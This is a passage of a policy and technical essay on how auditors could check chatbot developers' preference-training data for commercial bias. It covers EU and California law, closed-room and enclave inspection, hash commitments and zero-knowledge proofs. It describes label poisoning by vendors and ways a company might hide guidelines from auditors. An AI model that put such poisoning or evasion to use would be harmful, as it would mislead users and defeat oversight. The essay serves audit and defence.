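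Auditors in such a test would still know that some of the models were biased, and would look harder than they might in routine work. The researchers could reduce this problem by not telling them what proportion of the models are biased and by deciding independently whether to bias each one, so that finding a bias in one model gives no hint about the next. An audit firm could also occasionally include a model with a planted bias in its ordinary caseload without telling its staff.

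## Audit duties in law: ChatGPT in the EU and the new US rules

An outside auditor needs either a company's consent or a law that compels it to give access, and EU law now compels OpenAI to do so. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The act requires OpenAI to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors may demand whatever evidence they need to check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the act, but none of those duties explicitly covers commercial bias.

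### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The strictest DSA duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes these as only part of ChatGPT's European user base.

It was less obvious that a chatbot counts as a search engine. The 2022 act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) urged the European Commission in February to apply this definition based on what a service does. The Commission did so in its press release, reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web".

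The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet its new duties, though press accounts give start dates ranging from the end of November to the end of December. Once the duties apply, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service every year and take steps to reduce them. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI must also do so before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

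OpenAI must also publish an archive of the ads it runs. According to PPC Land, the archive has to show each ad's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach, and keep the entry for a year after the ad last appeared. This would make a before-and-after test of ChatGPT's answers much easier, because the auditor could look up which companies had started advertising and when. It would not help with partners who pay OpenAI for something other than ads. The archive may also be poor. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failures in X's ad archive.

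### What the auditors may demand

Article 37 of the act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, sets out the audit. The company pays for it, gives the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answers their questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the details, and several of them fit an audit of preference training surprisingly well:

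| What an auditor of preference training would want | Closest rule in the regulation |
|---|---|
| Preference records that show who made each label | Access to all data necessary for the audit, including personal data |
| Annotation guidelines that a data vendor holds | Help in getting information from third-party contractors |
| Answers from the people who chose the reward signals | Access to staff, and to any relevant subcontractors |
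| Tests on the model, beyond ordinary chat | Access to computer systems and testing environments |

The second row matters most, because Surge AI's list of websites showed that a vendor can have working rules the developer says it never saw. The regulation's introductory text gives the example of training material or guidance used by contractors who moderate content. Annotation is a different job from moderation, but in both, outside workers apply written rules that the public doesn't see.

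The same text mentions chat functions built on large language models. Auditors should first examine the company's own compliance controls. If those controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditors should combine several methods, and they may collect answers from the live service or try to provoke bad ones.

The company cannot refuse auditors anything on grounds of confidentiality. Auditors must keep what they learn secret, even after the audit ends, but under Article 37 this secrecy must not adversely affect the audit. The company can publish a version of the report without the confidential parts, so an auditor might read every clause of OpenAI's guidelines while the public learns only whether the company complied.

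The auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute confidence. The regulation treats a deliberate omission by the company, including one in the test environment it provides, as a misstatement that the audit should be designed to find. Hiding a second set of guidelines from the auditors would plainly count as such an omission.

Auditors choose their own methods, but the regulation, less reassuringly, requires them to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself. If the company meets its benchmarks and the auditors only have remarks about them, the verdict is "positive with comments". If OpenAI offered its measures of user trust as the benchmark for independent answers, an auditor might have to pass the company and only comment that trust is a poor measure. A bolder auditor could argue that such a benchmark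 can't establish compliance.

If the verdict is not fully positive, the company has a month from receiving the auditors' recommendations to report what it will do about them. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

The first audited period begins four months after notification, and the auditors have up to a year from then to finish their report, so the first report on ChatGPT could arrive as late as around the end of 2027. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and an auditor who arrived a year after an episode like that would depend entirely on the records the company had kept.

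### How independent the auditors have to be

Article 37 bars a firm from auditing a company if, in the previous 12 months, it sold that company other services related to the audited matters. The firm must also promise not to sell the company such services for 12 months after the audit. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

The Commission interprets "other services" broadly, to include consulting on internal controls and one-off tests of a company's systems, though a firm that has audited the company's accounts remains eligible. If OpenAI hired a specialist laboratory to check whether ads were affecting ChatGPT's answers, and the check related to OpenAI's DSA duties, the laboratory would probably have to wait a year before joining the official audit. Few organisations know how to audit preference data, so this rule could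 exclude some of the best qualified. The auditing organisation may use subcontractors with the necessary expertise, but they must meet the same independence conditions.

The company chooses its own auditor (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Article 37 requires auditors to have proven expertise and objectivity, and leaves the company to verify both. It does not require accreditation, although a law firm's note on Mondaq calls the auditors "accredited". An audit firm that hopes to be rehired for up to ten years has some reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed.

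Commercial bias also creates a conflict of interest that these rules hardly address, because they concern the auditor's ties to OpenAI and to legal persons connected with it. An accounting firm that advises one of ChatGPT's biggest advertisers would pass all three specific tests, although its client would gain from favourable answers and lose if an audit stopped them. An auditor of commercial bias should disclose such clients, most obviously in the declaration of interests that Article 37 requires in every report.

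### Whether preference data fall within reach

Auditors have a right of access to data "necessary for the performance of the audit", and the audit checks compliance with the DSA. An auditor can therefore insist on seeing the annotation guidelines only if they are relevant to one of OpenAI's duties under the DSA. The most likely one is the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it is open to dispute how much of ChatGPT the designation covers and whether commercial bias counts as a systemic risk.

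Marco Bassini of Tilburg University notes in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, that only some of ChatGPT's features work like a search engine. He leaves open whether the Commission will apply the Digital Services Act (DSA) to those features or to the whole service. He sees a deeper problem in that the DSA covers intermediaries that pass on other people's content, while a chatbot writes most of its own. Joan Barata, an expert on platform law, told Tech Policy Press before the designation that treating ChatGPT as a search engine could be problematic for much the same reason. He wanted to separate tools that only assist a search from those that deliver elaborated answers, even when those answers start from a search.

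Vermeulen and Lemoine read Article 34 more broadly. It requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems", and they think there is a case for counting the chat function as a related system. Even if it isn't one, they argue, the article allows scrutiny of how the model is designed and used, "from training data to output ranking". They don't discuss preference data by name, but that phrase easily covers it. The Commission has claimed the power to investigate the functionalities behind ChatGPT and, "where applicable, any related system", without saying which systems it means.

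The broader view seems stronger for preference training. A shopper who asks ChatGPT for running shoes may well trigger a web search, and the model that writes up the results has had preference training. If training on the labels made it favour a brand, that bias affects its search answers as much as its other answers. So even on Bassini's narrower reading, an auditor would have reason to ask for the labels behind a model that answers searches. Asking for labels used only for, say, a coding tool would be harder to justify.

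The second dispute is harder for anyone who wants commercial bias audited. The Commission's notice lists illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, electoral processes and public security. A chatbot's biased shoe recommendations do not, at first sight, fit any of these categories, and OpenAI could reasonably object that an audit of systemic risks should not cover brand preferences.

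But the fundamental rights that Article 34 names include a high level of consumer protection. The article also requires the company to consider how its algorithms, its systems for selecting and presenting ads and its data practices influence the risks. Someone could therefore argue that secretly steering millions of shoppers towards paying companies is a systemic risk to consumers. The argument is plausible for a large bias towards advertisers, but weaker for a bias as small as the one Finke and Casper measured in OpenAI's models. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to have to account for its advertising system in the risk assessment anyway.

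The legal basis for auditing bias towards certain news sources is stronger, because Article 34 names media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should therefore cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. If a vendor working on ChatGPT gave annotators a list telling them to avoid the New York Times and draw on Bloomberg, as Surge AI did for work on Claude, an auditor could ask for the list as evidence about a named risk. The auditor would not first have to argue that Article 34 covers commercial bias.

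Once past these disputes, the auditor could start from OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. If OpenAI relied on that promise as a safeguard in its risk assessment, the auditor would have to find out whether the safeguard worked, and would need the annotation guidelines and the records behind each reward signal to do so. If the assessment didn't mention the risk, the auditor would first have to make the bolder finding that OpenAI had overlooked it.

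Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X was able to publish three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, the chatbot it had built into its platform. She examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission began investigating Grok in January 2026. If it sets a clear rule on related systems in that case, OpenAI's auditors will be able to use it.

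### Access for researchers

Vetted researchers can separately request internal data under Article 40 to study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. Other researchers may collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

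Like an auditor, a researcher requesting preference data would have to connect the request to a systemic risk. Safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets would be a further obstacle. Early experience is not encouraging. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, PPC Land reports. Most applications for ChatGPT data will involve the Irish regulator, which may do better.

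A narrower request might succeed more easily. A researcher could ask for the monthly number of preference pairs in which only one answer names an advertiser, and the monthly share of those pairs in which that answer won. These figures would include no conversations or annotators' names. They would also be enough for a rough version of the regression test if OpenAI added some measure of answer quality.

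### What earlier audits achieved

Other large services have now been through three yearly rounds. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives the impression that auditors are willing to criticize the companies that choose and pay them, but are not especially thorough. FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected the company's reasons for not checking ages across the site. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI, which also audited AliExpress, found that it had not shown that its measures against illegal and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough.

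The most serious criticism is that many auditors declined to judge anything that regulators were already investigating. KPMG did not assess TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties or its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of Shein, including some about how the shop explains its recommendations and lets users change them. The auditors argued that regulators had evidence they could not see. That is an honest position, but if the Commission investigated whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers, the yearly audit might not cover that question until the case closed. Cases are slow. The Commission fined Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment two years after designating it.

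The reports are also getting harder to compare. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram and cut their combined length by 45%, and several companies changed how they score risks. Tracking whether ChatGPT becomes more commercial from one year to the next would require consistent measurements, which OpenAI has no obvious incentive to maintain.

Scott and Jahangir describe findings about age checks, fraud and recommendations. They describe nothing like an examination of the labels used to train a language model, so the first auditors of ChatGPT would have little precedent to follow.

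### The AI Act's paperwork

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, comes closer to the training process. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents. Developers have to describe the training methods and key design choices, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". They also have to describe the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how they obtained, selected and curated the data, and any methods for detecting identifiable biases. Developers of the most capable models must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

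Preference data are training data, so a faithful description should include them. For the GPT-4o update, an accurate entry on what the model was designed to optimise for would have mentioned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. But the annex requires only a description, not the records themselves. A developer could truthfully write that professional annotators compared answers for helpfulness, without mentioning a clause in the guidelines about its own spreadsheet program. Whether annotation guidelines count among the methods of curation is open to interpretation.

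The public sees much less. Article 53 also requires a summary of the training content, and the Commission published a template for it in 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers human feedback. Developers use it to report the kinds and sources of their data, including whether they trained on users' interactions with the model. A reader could learn from the summary that a company had used its customers' conversations, but not that it had rewarded answers for keeping customers coming back.

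The developer hands over the full documentation when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and no independent auditor routinely reads it. Under Article 91, the Commission can also request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the annotation guidelines themselves. If that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model directly. It can request access through an API or further technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 78 requires the officials and experts to protect trade secrets and to request only data that are strictly necessary.

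These powers are considerable, and they suit preference data better than the DSA's do. Their weakness is again their purpose. Article 53 requires developers to document what they did but does not forbid them to favour a sponsor, so a company that accurately recorded a commercial clause would comply. The act's definition of systemic risk refers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and commercial bias would have to be large and widespread to qualify.

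The two laws could complement each other. The DSA provides for yearly audits and gives the auditor a right to enter the company's premises, while the AI Act requires the developer to document what it trained the model for. If OpenAI's documentation of its reward signals contradicted what its engineers told the auditor, that would be an audit finding.

### The American measures

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, tied audits to liability. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify AI models, and a certified developer could use this as a defence if sued over personal injury or property damage. Because bad shopping advice rarely causes either, developers would have had little reason to seek certification that their preference data were free of commercial bias, and certifiers would have had little reason to check for it.

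AB 1405, another California bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and standards for their independence. These rules could apply to an audit of any subject, including commercial bias. The bill would have improved audits required by other laws, but it did not itself require developers to give anyone access to their preference data.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. An auditor hired under the accord could read a company's annotation guidelines only if the company agreed to show them, as was already the case for American auditors.

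## Trade secrets, privacy and audits that keep the data hidden

American law gives outside auditors no general right to see a developer's preference data, and developers have reasons to keep it secret. A court is now considering some of those reasons in a case about a much smaller demand. In December 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

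### What California requires

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones and any released since 2022. According to Public.Law's copy of *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who supplied or owned the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how many data points they contain, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

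The law covers human feedback because its definition of training includes "testing, validating, or fine tuning", as the National Law Review notes, and RLHF is a form of fine-tuning. For a labeled dataset, however, the developer only has to describe the types of labels. A statement that annotators marked the better of two answers would probably be enough. The law's list of 12 topics is open-ended, but none of them covers annotation guidelines.

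AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

### xAI's objections and the judge's answers

xAI called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If California forced it to reveal them, xAI argued, the state would be taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The company also argued that the law was too vague and that it compelled speech, contrary to the First Amendment.

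On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. To get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its three arguments.

Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had mostly described what AI companies do in general. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the order, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The company can still supply such details, and courts can receive them under seal.

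Sokhansanj, writing before the ruling, found points in favor of both sides. AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed, when a company could reasonably have expected to keep its data private, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries as general as theirs, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal any trade secrets.

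The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. Courts are usually strict with laws that make a company communicate with the public, but more lenient when the communication is commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably falls under the lenient rule because the summaries help people choose between AI products. California would then have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every consumer. Still, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use.

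Vaguer summaries make it easier for California to argue that they give away no secrets, but harder to argue that they help consumers.

One of xAI's complaints was that the law was meant to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and so to influence what Grok said. Bernal traced that phrase to the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the law. He added that consumers are entitled to consider perceived political bias in the data when they choose a model. The same reasoning would presumably apply to commercial bias.

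xAI appealed. In its reply brief, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, thought that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and noted that they cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

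The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a clear ruling would leave the constitutional questions open.

### What the companies posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* fits on one page. It mentions human feedback only in a list of sources, as information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It gives the size of OpenAI's data as trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words, and their equivalents in images and sound) but does not describe the types of labels.

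Anthropic's document is longer and lists "human preference data" as one of four types, along with text, images, and safety and adversarial data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers it perhaps the best of the three but still thinks it falls short of the law. For example, Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024.

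xAI posted its own summary the day after it sued, and described it as a high-level disclosure that reveals no trade secrets. According to Popular AI, it too names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In a separate summary for the EU, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5*, the company mentions "data from users and contractors", which could include preference labels.

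In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin compared the first two disclosures, by OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that neither company identified a single dataset. Goodwin expects other developers to copy them.

### Why a better summary would not be enough

A complete and truthful summary could not reveal commercial bias either. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons from a data vendor where a dishonest manager has reversed every label in which a client's running shoe lost. The developer would give the same answers on all 12 topics as for the honest dataset, because the vendor, the number of records, the type of label and the dates are unchanged, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the labels themselves.

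If the developer itself had changed the labels, it would have to disclose that it had modified the data and why. But a phrase as general as OpenAI's "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" could cover almost any change. OpenAI's stated purpose is to improve performance and accuracy.

More specific summaries would still help an auditor plan. If they named each vendor and gave the dates of each dataset, the auditor would know whom to ask for working guidelines and which advertising contracts were in force during annotation.

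### Contracts, private chats and security

Contracts can also keep the data hidden. Lambert reports that contracts with data vendors often forbid the developer to release the data, so a developer that wanted to be open might need the vendor's permission. Annotators commonly sign confidentiality agreements, which discourage them from showing an auditor their guidelines or mentioning an instruction that a supervisor gave only in conversation. Material from Meta's and Surge AI's projects became public through leaks.

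Preference data can also contain people's private conversations. Anthropic may train on users' chats if they allow it, and on material they submit through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*. Users who agree to this have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations. Removing names offers limited protection. When AOL published search logs in 2006 with numbers in place of names, New York Times reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A long chat about an illness or a divorce could identify a person just as easily.

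Publishing the data also poses a security risk, because safety training needs examples of dangerous requests, sometimes with dangerous answers, which would be useful to people who want to cause harm. Rivals could also train their own models on the comparisons, which may have cost several dollars each.

These obstacles don't always prevent publication, since Anthropic released the HH-RLHF dataset in 2022. But crowdworkers held those conversations for research, so releasing them didn't raise the problem of customers' privacy. A developer could not release the ratings from a live chatbot as easily.

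### Showing the data to an auditor without publishing them

Most of these objections concern publication and are much weaker when one auditor reads the data in confidence. A trade secret keeps its value if the auditor doesn't disclose it. The developer can replace each annotator's name with a consistent code, which still lets the auditor find out whether one group of annotators is responsible for a bias. If vendor contracts prevent an audit, the developer could insist on an audit clause the next time it buys data and have the vendor release annotators from confidentiality for that purpose.

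Some American laws already make a similar distinction. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, another California law on AI transparency, lets developers leave trade secrets out of what they publish, and that some other rules call for disclosure to regulators instead of the public. Bernal's order also distinguishes laws that make a company speak to the public from laws that make it report to the government. A law requiring companies to give auditors confidential access might therefore survive a free-speech challenge more easily than AB 2013, although Bernal was not ruling on such a law. The EU already requires such access for ChatGPT's auditors.

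Letting an auditor inspect the data still carries risks. The auditor may later work for a competitor and can't forget what the data looked like. Any extra copy of the data could be stolen, and users may not want even one stranger to read their chats. Careful arrangements for the inspection can reduce these risks.

The simplest way to audit data while keeping it hidden is to inspect it in a closed room. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it inspect training data on a computer without internet access at its San Francisco office, as The Hollywood Reporter reported. That inspection concerned copyright, but the same arrangement could be used to audit for commercial bias. The auditor would bring search and regression programs, run them on the company's machine, and leave with a written report that the company had checked for personal details and trade secrets. The company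 should not be able to remove the findings.

An enclave, a protected part of a processor, does much the same with hardware. It keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program ran. The auditor and the developer agree on a program, the developer loads the records, and only the agreed results come out. The auditor never sees a conversation, and the developer can't secretly replace the program with one that always finds nothing.

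Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the protection slowed most typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7%.

Enclaves are vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine, and the company under audit may own it. *TEE.fail* (2025) extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves using physical access to the memory and equipment that cost less than $1,000. With such keys, an operator can forge attestations. An auditor should therefore prefer a machine kept outside the company's premises.

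### Fixing the dataset before choosing what to read

Another problem with both closed rooms and enclaves is that the auditor sees only what the company loads, so a company could prepare a clean copy of its dataset before the audit. A cryptographic commitment prevents the company from changing that copy once the audit begins, and lets the auditor check a large dataset by reading a small part of it.

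1. The developer runs each record, including its label and the version of the guidelines that applied, through a hash function. This is a program that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, its hash. Changing a single letter changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The developer adds a random number to each record beforehand, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing them.
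2. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one is left. The developer gives this last hash to the auditor, along with the number of records. It reveals nothing about the contents but fixes all of them.
3. Only now does the auditor pick record numbers at random, for example 418,203.
4. The developer shows record 418,203 and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the last one. For about a million records, 20 are enough. If the result doesn't match, the developer has changed something.

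The developer must commit before it learns the record numbers. Otherwise, it would only need to clean those records.

Suppose 0.5% of the records carry a commercial instruction, meaning that the guidelines attached to them told the annotator to prefer a partner's product. The chance that a random record is free of it is 0.995, and the chance that n random records are all free of it is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

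1 − 0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

so the auditor needs 598 records. The size of the dataset hardly matters, and at two minutes per record the reading takes about 20 hours. An auditor who fails to recognise half of the instructions, perhaps because somebody worded them discreetly, needs about twice as many.

| Share of records with the instruction | Sample if the auditor recognises every one | Sample if the auditor recognises half |
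|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Even if a sample of 598 records is clean, nearly 5,000 records in a dataset of a million could carry the instruction. The auditor would have had about a one in 20 chance of missing them all. But those records would make up less than 0.5% of the dataset, and Baumgärtner and colleagues made models promote brands by adding 1% to 5% of comparisons.

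This calculation works for finding written evidence, but not for detecting a statistical tilt, where no single record looks wrong. Suppose one record in 500 compares equally good responses that differ by brand, and one brand wins 55% of those comparisons. The 598-record sample would contain only about one such comparison. To detect the tilt, the auditor would need roughly 390,000 random records or a search of the whole committed dataset.

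The commitment would be more useful if the developer made it early. The vendor and the developer could both sign the hash of each weekly batch of labels on the day of delivery. If the labels changed later, the auditor would know that the change happened at the developer. To catch changes at the vendor, the labelling software would have to record a hash when an annotator makes a choice.

### Linking the data to the model

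A developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this with a scheme in which the developer keeps a transcript of training, with the data in the order of use, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that decide the model's starting point and the order of the data, so it can't choose them later to fit a false transcript.

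The checker then tests the transcript in two ways. One test reruns short stretches of training from one checkpoint to see whether the result roughly matches the next. The other looks for the temporary improvement in how well a language model predicts text after training on it. If the transcript lists a batch of data between the fifth and sixth checkpoints, the sixth should show this improvement on that batch. If it doesn't, the developer may have trained on something else.

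Most of the experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the method caught a wide range of forged transcripts. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not detect small additions to the data. This is a serious gap for commercial bias, because a few per cent of slanted comparisons can be enough to bias a model. The models they tested were also learning to predict text. A version for preference data would have to detect which of two answers the model had learned to favour, because reversing a preference label leaves both answers unchanged.

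Repeating the whole training run would detect even one extra record if training on the same data always gave exactly the same result. Normally it doesn't, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records which way it rounded the doubtful cases, so that the auditor can round them the same way. This method exactly reproduced the training and fine-tuning of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three kinds of Nvidia chip.

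This approach suits preference training better than pretraining because the reward model and the final tuning take far less computation. The auditor could accept the pretrained model as given and repeat only the later stages. With DPO, there is only one such stage. With a separate reward model, the auditor would also have to repeat the reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes new answers at every step. Nobody seems to have repeated this step exactly for a large model. The auditor would also need the weights, so the work would have to take place in the closed room or the enclave.

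### Answers without access

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a calculation without seeing the data behind it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to let outsiders audit a dataset they never see. The developer publishes commitments to its data and its model's weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a question written as a program. The developer runs the program privately and returns the answer, with a second proof that it ran that program on the committed data. The process does make the model's architecture public.

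To check for commercial bias, the program could calculate the figures that a researcher might request under EU law, such as how often an answer won a comparison when it alone named an advertiser. The auditor would see no conversations and wouldn't have to trust OpenAI's calculations.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested audits, including ones for copyright and censorship, on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. Proving the training of a chatbot would take far more computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step, using 16 examples, for an image model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving one pass through 100,000 examples would take 6,250 steps and about 65 days. The smallest InstructGPT model had 130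 times as many parameters as that image model.

Proving what a finished model does with a text is much easier. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. This could help with measuring answer quality, the hardest part of the regression test. If a judge model of that size compared the two answers in each of the 780 pairs that the test needs, with one such proof per comparison, the proofs would take at most 195 hours, or about eight days on one machine. An auditor could also request proofs that a chatbot's answers came from the committed weights, to check that customers are using the audited model. At 15 minutes per proof, this is fast enough for spot checks but too slow for every conversation.

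A zero-knowledge audit of the data looks feasible now, at least for simple counts, but a zero-knowledge proof that the data trained a large chatbot does not. A practical audit might use zero-knowledge proofs for the statistics and repeat the training in a secure enclave to check that the data produced the model.

An auditor who never sees the data only gets answers to questions that somebody thought of and could write as a program. A person who reads 598 records might notice a strange phrase in the guidelines or a product that isn't on the list of partners, both of which a program that counts brand names would miss.

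### What the proofs leave out

Cryptography can show that records are unchanged and that a calculation is correct, but not that the records were complete or honest when they were made. If a supervisor told annotators on a video call to prefer a partner's shoe, no record would contain the instruction, and the cryptographic commitment would preserve the resulting labels. The auditor might still detect the bias by regression, but would have to interview annotators to learn the cause.

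Data left out of the commitment are a different problem. An auditor who repeated the training exactly would detect missing records if the developer had trained on them, because the auditor's model would come out different. The auditor would not detect comparisons that a vendor withheld because they went against a client, since those never directly influenced the training. Nor would the auditor learn that the company had trained several models honestly and released the one whose users came back most often. If annotators saw a second set of guidelines on their screens and the developer committed only to the first, the auditor would find no evidence of the second.

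The auditor therefore also needs ordinary evidence, such as invoices, work orders, staff messages and the vendor's files. If an invoice covers 1.2 million comparisons but the developer has committed to one million, the auditor would have good reason to ask about the other 200,000.

### How far practice has got

The most developed plan for this kind of access comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. In AVERI's auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't establish whether a developer's claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate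 deception.

For preference data, the lowest level might mean that the company hands over a dataset and its guidelines, and the auditor has to trust that nothing is missing. Commitments, random sampling and interviews at the vendor would reduce how much the auditor takes on trust. The highest level would need something like a complete proof of training, as well as protection against unwritten instructions, which helps explain why Brundage and colleagues don't consider it feasible yet.

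No outside auditor appears to have published any examination of a leading developer's preference data for commercial bias. An auditor may have examined such data under a private contract, but a company that passed would have good reason to announce it. Technical limits do not justify the absence of the simplest kind of audit. A closed room, a hash of the dataset and 20 hours of reading would be enough to look for a written instruction to introduce such bias, and the developer would not have to publish any records.
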